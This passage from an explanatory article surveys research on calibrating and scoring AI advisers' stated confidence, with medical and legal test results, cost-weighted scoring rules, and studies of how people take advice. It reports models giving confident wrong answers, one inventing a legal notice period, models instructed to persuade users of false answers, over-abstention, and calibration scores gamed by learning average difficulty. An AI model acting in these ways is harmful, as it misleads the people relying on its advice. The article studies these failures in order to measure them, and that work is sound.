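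They trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The explanation lies in how reinforcement learning works. The model tries out replies, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It can't learn from a figure that it never states. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular figure, *u* the expected reward for that figure and *J* the average reward over all figures. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards the figure is

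π × (*u* − *J*)

If a model says "30%" once in a thousand replies, the push towards "30%" is at most a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst expected rewards, even if 30% is exactly right.

To fix this, the researchers first teach the model to state a wider range of confidence figures. The model attempts each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result, 1 or 0. If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 70% for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones, so the average target across all 50 attempts equals the true rate of 40%. The researchers then balance the examples so that every target figure appears equally often. On wrong answers, the model learns only to state low confidence, not to imitate the reasoning.

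The same reinforcement learning, starting from this wider range, gave a calibration error of 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics, and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on general questions. Discrimination rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on general questions. The results on general questions are more relevant to advice, because all the training questions were mathematical, and the calibration error there is still large.

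Cacioli ran into a similar problem when training Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence. His planned method used only questions that the model usually got right, so it learned to state high confidence from nearly every example, and discrimination fell from 0.554 to 0.509. After he put the harder questions back, discrimination rose to 0.774, but the model then stated almost only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli calls this second result exploratory because he changed the method after the first attempt failed.

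### ConfTuner and the problem of testing with the training score

ConfTuner, the method by Li and colleagues, trains only the confidence figure, using a version of the Brier score. It needs only a record of whether each answer was correct, not an estimate of the right confidence for each question. Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took four minutes on four graphics processors. Li and colleagues then tested three small models on new HotpotQA questions and on four unfamiliar sets covering trivia, school mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The table shows results before and after training, averaged over the unfamiliar sets.

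| | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets | Discrimination, HotpotQA | Discrimination, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

The improvement was uneven. Llama became almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but its calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell by less than half. Qwen remained badly calibrated on both. Ministral's discrimination stayed close to chance on StrategyQA, one of the unfamiliar sets.

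Li and colleagues also had the trained Llama model estimate confidence in answers that GPT-4o had written. Across the five sets, its estimates had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. A separate model may therefore provide more reliable confidence estimates than the model that gives the advice.

The gap between HotpotQA and the unfamiliar sets shows why a score is weaker evidence when the model was trained to improve it. Suppose a model gets 35% of one kind of question right but always states 100% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.65. If training teaches it to state 35% every time, the score falls to about 0.23 and the calibration error to zero, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. If it then stated 35% on a set of questions where it is right 85% of the time, it would be underconfident by 50 points.

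The Brier score is proper, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being correct. But it can get much of the improvement by learning the average difficulty of the training questions. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues tested their preparatory training by itself. On general questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but its discrimination also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612.

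A convincing test therefore needs kinds of questions that the model wasn't trained on, and at least one measure that training didn't target directly. Li and colleagues' results for discrimination on the unfamiliar question sets meet both requirements, and are better evidence for their method than the more impressive calibration figure on HotpotQA. Even without training on a test, developers can make its scores less reliable by trying many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. ConfidenceBench keeps its questions private to avoid contaminating training data, but every run sends them to the companies whose models it tests, and outsiders can't check the answer key.

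## Medical, legal and other advice where errors are costly

A model that scores well on trivia, where a wrong answer loses one mark, may still be a dangerous adviser. A wrong answer about a drug dose or a court deadline can do far more harm than a right one does good.

### Why ordinary test scores can mislead

Accuracy counts every miss equally, but Demir (2026) points out in *Commit or Abstain?* that a wrong legal citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention means one extra lookup for a lawyer. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support.

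Averages also hide rare cases. Suppose 1,000 people with headaches ask an adviser whether they are in danger, and five of them have bleeding in the brain. An adviser that tells everyone "It's harmless, 99.5% sure" is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.005, yet it misses all five emergencies. A patient who thinks a missed bleed is more than 199 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital could still use the figure to decide to go, but it doesn't show whether she is one of the five. To detect the missed emergencies, an evaluator has to score emergencies separately, and finding enough of them takes a very large sample.

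People who ask for advice often leave out relevant facts, whereas exam questions usually supply them and list the right answer among the options. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. An unreliable adviser diagnoses appendicitis with 98% confidence, then switches to a urinary tract infection with 95% confidence after hearing that the patient has diarrhoea. A reliable adviser asks questions first and reaches 90% confidence in gastroenteritis only after learning that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch.

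### Scoring advice by the cost of an error

An evaluator who knows how much harm a mistake would do can include that harm in the score. Suppose a saver asks whether she can withdraw money from her pension tax-free. Acting on a right answer would gain her £1,000, and acting on a wrong one would cost her £4,000. She breaks even if the answer has an 80% chance of being right, so that is her confidence threshold. A right answer that she acts on scores 1 point, a wrong one that she acts on scores −4, and an answer she ignores scores 0.

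These are the same points as in Kalai and colleagues' exam with a stated threshold, but here the user decides whether to act by comparing the adviser's stated confidence with her own threshold. This helps with models like those Wang and colleagues tested, whose decisions to answer hardly depended on the penalty for an error. Stated confidence shouldn't depend on the penalty either, because the penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. Users with different thresholds can therefore use the same confidence figure.

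At a threshold of 0.8, the saver would use all 70 answers from Adviser A, one of the two invented advisers described earlier. Of these, 49 are right, so she would score 49 − 21 × 4 = −35, or −0.35 for each of the 100 questions, which is worse than ignoring A altogether. From Adviser B, she would use only the 50 answers given at 90% confidence. Of these, 45 are right, so she would score 45 − 5 × 4 = 25, or 0.25 per question.

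An evaluator who doesn't know who will use the advice can average over many thresholds. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of threshold scores like this one. The Brier score is a good example. Give each threshold *t* the weight 2(1 − *t*), and add up the scores over all the thresholds at which a user would act, from 0 to the stated confidence *c*. The total is

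- 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer, which equals 1 − (1 − *c*)²
- −*c*² for a wrong answer

If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both lines equal *z* − (*c* − *z*)², which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model.

The Brier score puts only 1% of its total weight on thresholds above 0.9, where one wrong answer loses more than nine right answers gain, so it barely reflects the interests of people for whom mistakes are that harmful. That figure assumes a right answer earns one point at every threshold. If the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one instead added up to the same total at every threshold, the Brier score would weight all thresholds equally. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for a patient who gains about as much from good advice as anybody else but stands to lose far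 more from bad advice.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that gives every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight, with one point for a right answer at each. They call it the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). For one answer it is

- *c* if the answer is right
- *c* + ln(1 − *c*) if the answer is wrong

and the score for a set of answers is the average. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score is *c* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*). The slope of this expression is 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which is zero only when *c* = *p*, so an adviser does best by stating its true belief. An honest adviser also can't gain by giving an answer that it knows is wrong at 0% confidence, because at every threshold a likelier answer is worth at least as much as a less likely one.

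Confident errors affect the score most. A wrong answer scores −0.32 at 60% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%, while raising the confidence of a right answer from 90% to 99% gains only 0.09. Wu and colleagues also let evaluators change the weights. For safety-critical uses, they weight threshold *t* by 3*t*², which puts 27% of the total weight on thresholds above 0.9. The table scores the two advisers under both weightings and counts an admission of ignorance as 0.

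| Average score per question | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Threshold 0.8 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| BAS, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| BAS, safety-critical weights | −0.12 | 0.24 |

A's positive score with equal weights gives the saver little reassurance. A harms anyone who acts on its 90% answers with a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, but the harm is hidden in the average, which includes people for whom mistakes matter little. When the evaluator knows how serious an error would be, scoring at the matching threshold is more informative than averaging over any mix of thresholds.

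Two models can have similar expected calibration error (ECE) and very different BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688 and accuracies of 19.4% and 20.2%, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with close to 100% confidence. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99.99% adds at most ten percentage points to that answer's contribution to ECE but lowers its BAS from −1.40 to −8.21.

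*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that a drawback of this sensitivity is that a single error made with near-certainty can dominate the score. The penalty for an error at 100% confidence would be infinite, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%. A cap of 99% would have cut the penalty for each such error by more than half. The BAS of a model that often claims certainty therefore depends partly on the choice of cap.

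Wu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that BAS varied greatly with the kind of question. All 12 scored above zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, with results from 0.39 to 0.76, but below zero on SimpleQA. Putting more weight on high thresholds also widened the gap between models with similar accuracy and ECE. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o answered 92.1% and 91.3% of the MedQA questions correctly, with ECEs of 0.026 and 0.035. They scored 0.76 and 0.70 with equal weights, but 0.60 and 0.47 with safety-critical weights.

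### Medical questions without a right answer

MedQA gives a model complete cases and a list of answers that includes the right one. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tried removing these features. They gave five models the same 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence figure for each.

The first experiment added warnings to the questions. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis and asked the model to answer cautiously. With the strongest warning, average stated confidence was only slightly lower than with none, falling from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5.

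Tahermazandarani and colleagues see this as a failure to take in uncertainty. But the warnings removed no facts from the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same (78% to 80% for GPT-4o and 82% to 84% for GPT-5), so a calibrated model had little reason to become less confident. The experiment is better evidence of how calibration differs between models. GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy throughout, while Mistral 7B averaged 98.7% confidence without a warning and got half the questions wrong.

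An admission count would have been uninformative here because the prompt offered no way to abstain. A Brier score would have made Mistral's overconfidence obvious. The paper doesn't report Brier scores, but because Mistral's confidence was so near 100%, its score must have been about 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

The second experiment replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Every other option was wrong. The table gives the results for four of the models, with a score at a threshold of 0.8 worked out from them. (The published figures for the fifth, Llama 3 8B, conflict, since they include more confident wrong answers than wrong answers.)

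| | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong answer | Wrong answer, over 80% confident | Score per question at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% | −1.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% | −1.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | −3.04 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% | −0.74 |

Counting abstentions would rank GPT-4o first and GPT-5 last among the four models. That order is also right for users who act on every answer, because GPT-5 gave the most wrong answers. For users who act only on answers above 80% confidence, GPT-5 did less than half as much harm as GPT-4o. When uncertain, GPT-5 mostly stated lower confidence rather than abstaining.

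A Brier score would probably have favoured GPT-5 too. If each wrong answer carried the model's average confidence, the score for those answers would be about 0.48 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for GPT-4o. These estimates are rough because the published averages include the confidence that models reported when they abstained. The published ECE favours GPT-4o instead, at 0.486 compared with 0.600 for GPT-5. It counts each abstention as a right answer, and GPT-5 abstained less often.

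The abstention rates may understate the models' knowledge. The questions kept all their clinical facts and lacked only the correct option, so a model that reached the correct diagnosis could abstain only by choosing "insufficient information", which was false. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option. The test also can't detect excessive caution, since a model that chose "insufficient information" every time would have scored 100%. None of the five models tested is a current frontier model.

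### Confidence as a consultation goes on

Ren and colleagues asked models for a diagnosis after giving them 1% (a single exchange or sentence), 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each patient's information. They used 171 synthetic patients, 231 doctor–patient dialogues and 181 exam cases with the multiple-choice options removed. At each level, they estimated the model's confidence with 27 methods, including four in which the model assesses its own answer.

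The study tested whether confidence rose along with accuracy as facts came in, and whether it was higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. No existing kind of method did well throughout. Some of the methods that ask the model for its confidence did better than the rest on the synthetic patients and the dialogues, but markedly worse on the exam cases than methods based on word probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on exam results to choose a method for consultations.

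Ren and colleagues also propose a method of their own, MedConf, which checks how much of the necessary evidence the patient has supplied:

1. The model makes a provisional diagnosis.
2. It looks up the symptoms of that disease in medical sources and notes how important each one is.
3. It marks each symptom as supported by the patient's account, contradicted by it, or missing from it.
4. A weighted sum of these marks gives the confidence figure.

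With Llama 3.1 on the synthetic patients, MedConf's correlation with accuracy was 0.41 higher than the average of the 27 other methods, and its discrimination was 0.129 higher. That average includes weak methods and is easy to beat, but Ren and colleagues report that MedConf also came first in every comparison. Correlation doesn't establish calibration, because stated confidence that is always 30 percentage points too high can still correlate perfectly with accuracy.

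Counting how often the model says "I don't know" would reveal nothing in this design, because the model has to name a disease even after one sentence. In a real consultation, it could ask for the missing fact, which is better than abstaining. An evaluator who counts only "I don't know" would miss these questions.

A Brier score at each level would help, but a trend in it is easy to misread. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time at the first level and 70% at the last, and always states 90% confidence. Its Brier score improves from 0.65 to 0.25, although its stated confidence never changed with the evidence. If the model had instead stated 20% and then 70%, its score would have worsened from 0.16 to 0.21. The evaluator has to compare each score with the one the model would have got by stating its actual accuracy at that level.

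### Legal advice

Demir's test resembles the medical test with missing answers, but also measures needless caution. It uses the 5,314 test passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset drawn from US court opinions. In each passage the court cites an earlier case, and the model must pick which of five holdings (statements of what a case decided) the citation refers to. Demir replaced the right holding in 1,670 passages with a similar one from another case, and added the option that none of the listed holdings applied. The other 3,644 passages kept their right answer.

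In passages where none of the holdings offered was right, six ordinary language models still picked one between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of these passages. But Jev also abstained on 26.2% of the passages that did have a right answer, compared with fewer than 8% for every ordinary model.

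Combining models worked better than relying on one. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent the rest to a person, Gemini's wrong citations fell by half. Disagreement between models is a practical signal because detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 Indian contract law scenarios to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI through the interfaces the public uses, and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Average confidence was 9.4 for ChatGPT, 9.1 for Meta AI and 8.8 for Perplexity.

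| | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 for every verdict it got wrong. A client might act only on verdicts with those ratings, gaining one point for each right verdict and losing four for each wrong one. Even if all 41 of Meta AI's right verdicts were also rated 9 or 10, the client would lose an average of 0.58 points per case. On the same generous assumption, the client would gain 0.62 points per case with ChatGPT and 0.17 with Perplexity.

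Ten scenarios concerned a 2018 change in the law, and the three systems got seven, six and five right. One scenario depended on whether the change applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had reopened that question by recalling its earlier ruling, but Meta AI treated it as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. In another scenario, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, where the statute requires 30 days' notice.

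The prompt encouraged this behaviour by requiring each system to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. Admitting ignorance would have broken the instructions. John and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure may have raised the confidence figures. Sixty cases are too few to show whether ChatGPT and Perplexity differ in how often they make confident errors, though Meta AI's result is hard to attribute to chance.

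### When silence does harm

All the scores above count an abstention as zero, as if the user were no worse off for having asked. That assumption is reasonable for a lawyer who can look the case up, but not for someone with no doctor nearby, who may take "I can't say" as a reason to wait.

The evaluator can give silence a cost of its own. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost *L*, and an abstention cost *d*. Answering is then better than abstaining when

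*p* > (*L* − *d*) / (*L* + 1)

With *L* = 4 and *d* = 0, the threshold is 0.8, as before. If silence does as much harm as a right answer does good, so that *d* = 1, the threshold falls to 0.6. If silence is as harmful as an error, the adviser should always give its best answer. The same model, with the same calibration, should therefore answer at lower confidence when the person has no other source of advice.

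Neither BAS nor an admission count reflects this. An adviser that states 0% confidence every time has a BAS of 0, which is higher than the score of any of Wu and colleagues' 12 models on SimpleQA. When they corrected Llama 3.3's overconfidence using a separate set of questions, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to 0.02. The correction removed nearly all the harm, but a score so close to zero means the model was still almost useless.

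The harm an adviser does by not answering also depends on the question. Someone with chest pain needs to know whether to call an ambulance, and an adviser may be 99% sure that they should but only 40% sure of the diagnosis. Declining to name the disease does little harm if the adviser still tells them to call. An evaluator should therefore score confidence in the recommendation that the person will act on, but the medical exam questions here often don't require one.

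When a safe alternative exists, a confident error is usually worse than a needless abstention, but Demir's figures show that a model can still abstain too often. Compared with Gemini, Jev wrongly picked a holding 7.7 percentage points less often when none was right, and abstained at least 18 points more often when one was. In Demir's test, where 31% of passages had no right answer, Jev caused at least five needless lookups for each wrong pick it avoided. If only 5% of a lawyer's real searches lacked a right answer, the ratio would be about 45 to one. These ratios leave out wrong picks in passages that did have a right answer, where Jev's caution probably prevented some more. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how many needless lookups are as bad as one wrong citation, so choosing between the two models requires a judgement that no measure of confidence can provide.

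## Judging advice before its outcome is known

The medical and legal tests described so far had answer keys. People usually have to act on advice before anyone can tell whether it was right, and sometimes nobody ever can.

### Four obstacles to checking

The outcome often comes late. A saver who follows a retirement plan may wait thirty years to learn whether it was good, and by then the model that recommended it will no longer be in use. Jones and colleagues add that even an outcome that comes quickly can be hard to interpret, because a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the career advice the applicant followed.

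Some outcomes never become known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime. If the court jails the suspect, nobody finds out what they would have done if released.

Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If an adviser warns that a bank will probably fail and customers rush to withdraw their savings, the warning may cause the failure. If the warning instead prompts the government to rescue the bank, a sound warning will look like a false alarm. An evaluator can sometimes avoid this problem by recording predictions without showing them to anyone who could act on them, but withholding a good warning in an emergency would be wrong.

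Waiting for the outcome doesn't help evaluate advice when experts dispute what counts as right. Appeal courts overturn judgments that lower courts considered correct, and people who agree on all the facts of a bail decision may still disagree about whether it was fair.

### What people do without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested how much people learn about an adviser when nobody tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far participants would still follow the adviser.

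The third of the four experiments is the most informative, because it randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to see or not see the right answer after each question. Some had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint. The last question was always the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the wrong answer.

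| | After a helpful adviser | After an unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, right answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, right answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, right answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers, but there was also no sign that they had learned to avoid them. The 67% all gave up a right answer because of an adviser that had earned their trust, so that result is not a success either.

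Participants could recognize some bad arguments. In the conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting some of its errors didn't make them warier of it on the last question. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, participants correctly rated the helpful adviser as making fewer errors, yet they followed the two advisers almost equally often (90% and 89%).

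These results come from students at one American university, who had five short conversations in a single session and no reward for accuracy. The fourth experiment used a broader group of adults, but all of them received feedback. The advisers also had instructions to persuade, so they may have expressed less doubt than a model that errs by accident would. The experiments therefore don't test the humility heuristic. They do show that a user who has only the conversation to judge by can fail to notice that an adviser has been wrong every time. An adviser's manner can even mislead the user, since the models acknowledged the participant's point of view more often when they were arguing for a false answer.

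Even people who have seen an adviser's record may not correct for the adviser's overconfidence. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, had 60 people watch pairs of fictitious advisers perform a simple visual task 120 times, with the advisers' confidence and the right answer displayed. The participants then placed bets when the two advisers disagreed. The results didn't support the prediction that participants would discount an overconfident adviser's stated confidence on each bet. Calibration did have some effect, because more confident advisers were more influential only when they were also calibrated. An evaluator who knows that an adviser's "90%" claims are right 70% of the time should therefore tell users "70%" instead of expecting them to make the correction.

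Stated confidence isn't a good replacement for feedback. In *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) ran two experiments to test whether people would use an adviser's confidence in place of feedback on how well they were doing, and found limited signs that they learned from it.

### Borrowing a record from similar questions

If nobody can check an adviser's answer, an evaluator can check its answers to similar questions. For a question about how a new pension rule applies, the evaluator would

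1. collect questions about older rules that courts have since settled
2. put them to the adviser under the same prompt, without access to the rulings
3. work out how often the adviser was right at each level of confidence
4. use that figure for the new answer, so that "90%" becomes 70% if that is how often the earlier answers were right.

The last step assumes that calibration carries over. If *C* is the stated confidence and *Z* is 1 for a right answer, the assumption is

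Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*, unsettled question) = Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*, settled question)

The new questions may be harder, as long as the adviser lowers its confidence to match, but models often don't. After ConfTuner training, for example, Llama was well calibrated on the kind of question it had trained on but much less so on unfamiliar ones.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) describes two problems with testing forecasters on past events. A language model's training data may include the outcome, and some new questions have no suitable precedents, as with pandemics before 2020.

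Settled cases can also differ from unsettled ones because of how they were settled. Suppose a model gives each of 200 suspects a 30% chance of reoffending. A judge who knows more about them releases the 100 with better prospects, and 20 reoffend. Of the 100 kept in jail, 40 would have reoffended if released. The model is perfectly calibrated across all 200, but only the released suspects' outcomes can be observed, and they make its 30% look ten points too high. Lowering its predictions to match would make them less accurate for the jailed suspects.

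An evaluator can test the assumption as far as the records allow. For long-range forecasts, the evaluator could fit the correction to one-year forecasts and test it on five-year ones. If it fails at five years, nobody should rely on it at thirty. Success at five years would be encouraging, but applying the correction to thirty-year forecasts would still depend on the assumption.

### Experts as a provisional answer key

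A panel of experts can judge advice now, and the evaluator can replace the panel's verdict if the real outcome becomes known. But treating the panel as infallible penalises calibrated advisers. Suppose the panel wrongly rejects 10% of right answers and wrongly accepts 10% of wrong ones. Of the answers that a calibrated adviser gives at 99% confidence, the panel will accept 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 89%. The adviser looks overconfident by ten percentage points, and it could improve its Brier score by stating 89% instead.

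Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for this when the panel's error rates are known. Let *e*₁ be the chance that it rejects a right answer and *e*₀ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Let *S*(*c*, 1) and *S*(*c*, 0) be the ordinary scores for a right and a wrong answer at confidence *c*. The corrected score is

- [(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*c*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*c*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the panel accepts the answer
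- [(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*c*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*c*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the panel rejects it.

With the Brier score and a panel that misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, an answer at 90% confidence scores −0.09 if the panel accepts it and 0.91 if the panel rejects it. A right answer therefore has an expected score of 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.01, and a wrong one has an expected score of 0.81. Both match the scores the answers would get from a perfect answer key.

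Individual scores can be negative, which a real Brier score cannot be, so only their average is meaningful. Evaluations with unreliable panels also need far more answers. With error rates of 40%, the two scores would be −1.59 and 2.41, so chance would have a much larger effect on the total.

The evaluator has to estimate the panel's error rates from cases with known outcomes and assume that the same rates apply to the other cases. The method also assumes that, given the correct answer, the panel's mistakes are independent of the adviser's. If doctors and a chatbot both rely on an outdated guideline, the panel will accept the chatbot's wrong answers in the cases where the chatbot is most confident. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence would then score −0.12, which is better than a perfect score, instead of its true score of 0.98.

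*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a trial of surrogate scoring on forecasts about whether scientific findings would hold up, many of which nobody would ever test. According to the paper, little can be said about whether the method identified the best forecasters until the true outcomes are known.

Disputed questions may have no agreed answer against which to measure the panel's errors. The evaluator can instead ask the adviser to predict the panel's judgment, as in "70% likely that most of these five judges would allow the appeal". This forecast can be checked, but it measures how well the adviser predicts the judges' views rather than how well it judges what is just.

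### Checking answers against each other

If an adviser gives an event a 70% chance and later gives its negation a 50% chance, at least one figure must be wrong, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. An evaluator who knows only how the two questions are related can detect this error before the outcome is known, but can't tell which figure is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether the probabilities GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for an event and its negation added up to 100%. The totals were off by more than 20 points in 53% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 11% of GPT-4's. On a harder check that involved conditional probabilities, both models gave seriously inconsistent answers more than half the time. GPT-3.5 also refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it to the same suspects when the researchers made their criminal records worse. Those models are old, but stronger systems can also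 contradict themselves. The chess program Leela, which plays far better than any human, sometimes changed its estimate of the winning chances drastically when the researchers merely rotated the board.

Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could make from it. At 70% and 50%, the adviser should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens and 50p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1, whatever happens. The actual measure uses a market with logarithmic prices, in which the guaranteed profit for probabilities *a* and *b* is

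−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)]

The measure is 0.043 for 70% and 50%, well above Paleka and colleagues' failure threshold of 0.01. It is also stricter near certainty. Two pairs whose sums are both ten points away from 100% can score differently: 50% and 60% score 0.010, while 89% and 1% score 0.057. This suits high-stakes advice, where the difference between 1% and 11% can matter a great deal.

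Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built on eight language models, then compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had since been resolved. The table gives the correlations, and the ranges cover two ways of measuring violations.

| | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
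|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Event and its negation | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| "Either of two events" | 0.14 to 0.24 | −0.31 to −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined figures are encouraging, especially as they mostly beat the exam. But Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The 0.92 is also the highest of forty correlations, so it probably overstates how well that check would do on new models. A correlation across forecasters helps to rank them, but a patient can't use it to work out whether one model's "90%" should be 70%.

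An adviser can pass many of the checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation check and two others. It also satisfies four more of the ten. It fails the conditional check, because if one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%. An adviser with a coherent but false view of the world would pass all ten. For example, an adviser that believes a harmless drug is deadly can put the chance of harm at 95% and the chance of no harm at 5% without contradiction.

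Consistency is also weaker evidence once developers aim for it. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

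### Scoring advisers against one another

Another approach uses several advisers and scores each by the others' reports. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each adviser gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

ln(actual share / predicted share)

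where the predicted share is a geometric mean. A further score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of a group of doctors say a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, but the group predicted that only 25% would. "Unsafe" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, while "safe" scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22, even though most doctors chose it. The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A doctor who believes the drug is unsafe expects that view to be more common than her colleagues predict, so she expects an honest answer to score best.

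This rewards sincerity, but a sincere doctor may still be wrong. The guarantee also requires the other respondents to be honest and the group to be large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a case with three respondents in which honesty is no longer the best strategy, so an evaluator with three models can't rely on the guarantee.

Liu and Chen's method comes closer to measuring accuracy. It treats another adviser's report as the panel's verdict and uses the surrogate score described above. Nobody knows the other advisers' error rates, so the evaluator estimates them from how often advisers agree. For yes/no questions, let *P* be the share whose true answer is "yes", *e*₁ the chance of a wrong "no" and *e*₀ the chance of a wrong "yes". If errors are independent once the truth is fixed, then

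- one adviser says "yes" with probability *P*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *P*)*e*₀
- two both say "yes" with probability *P*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *P*)*e*₀²
- three all say "yes" with probability *P*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *P*)*e*₀³

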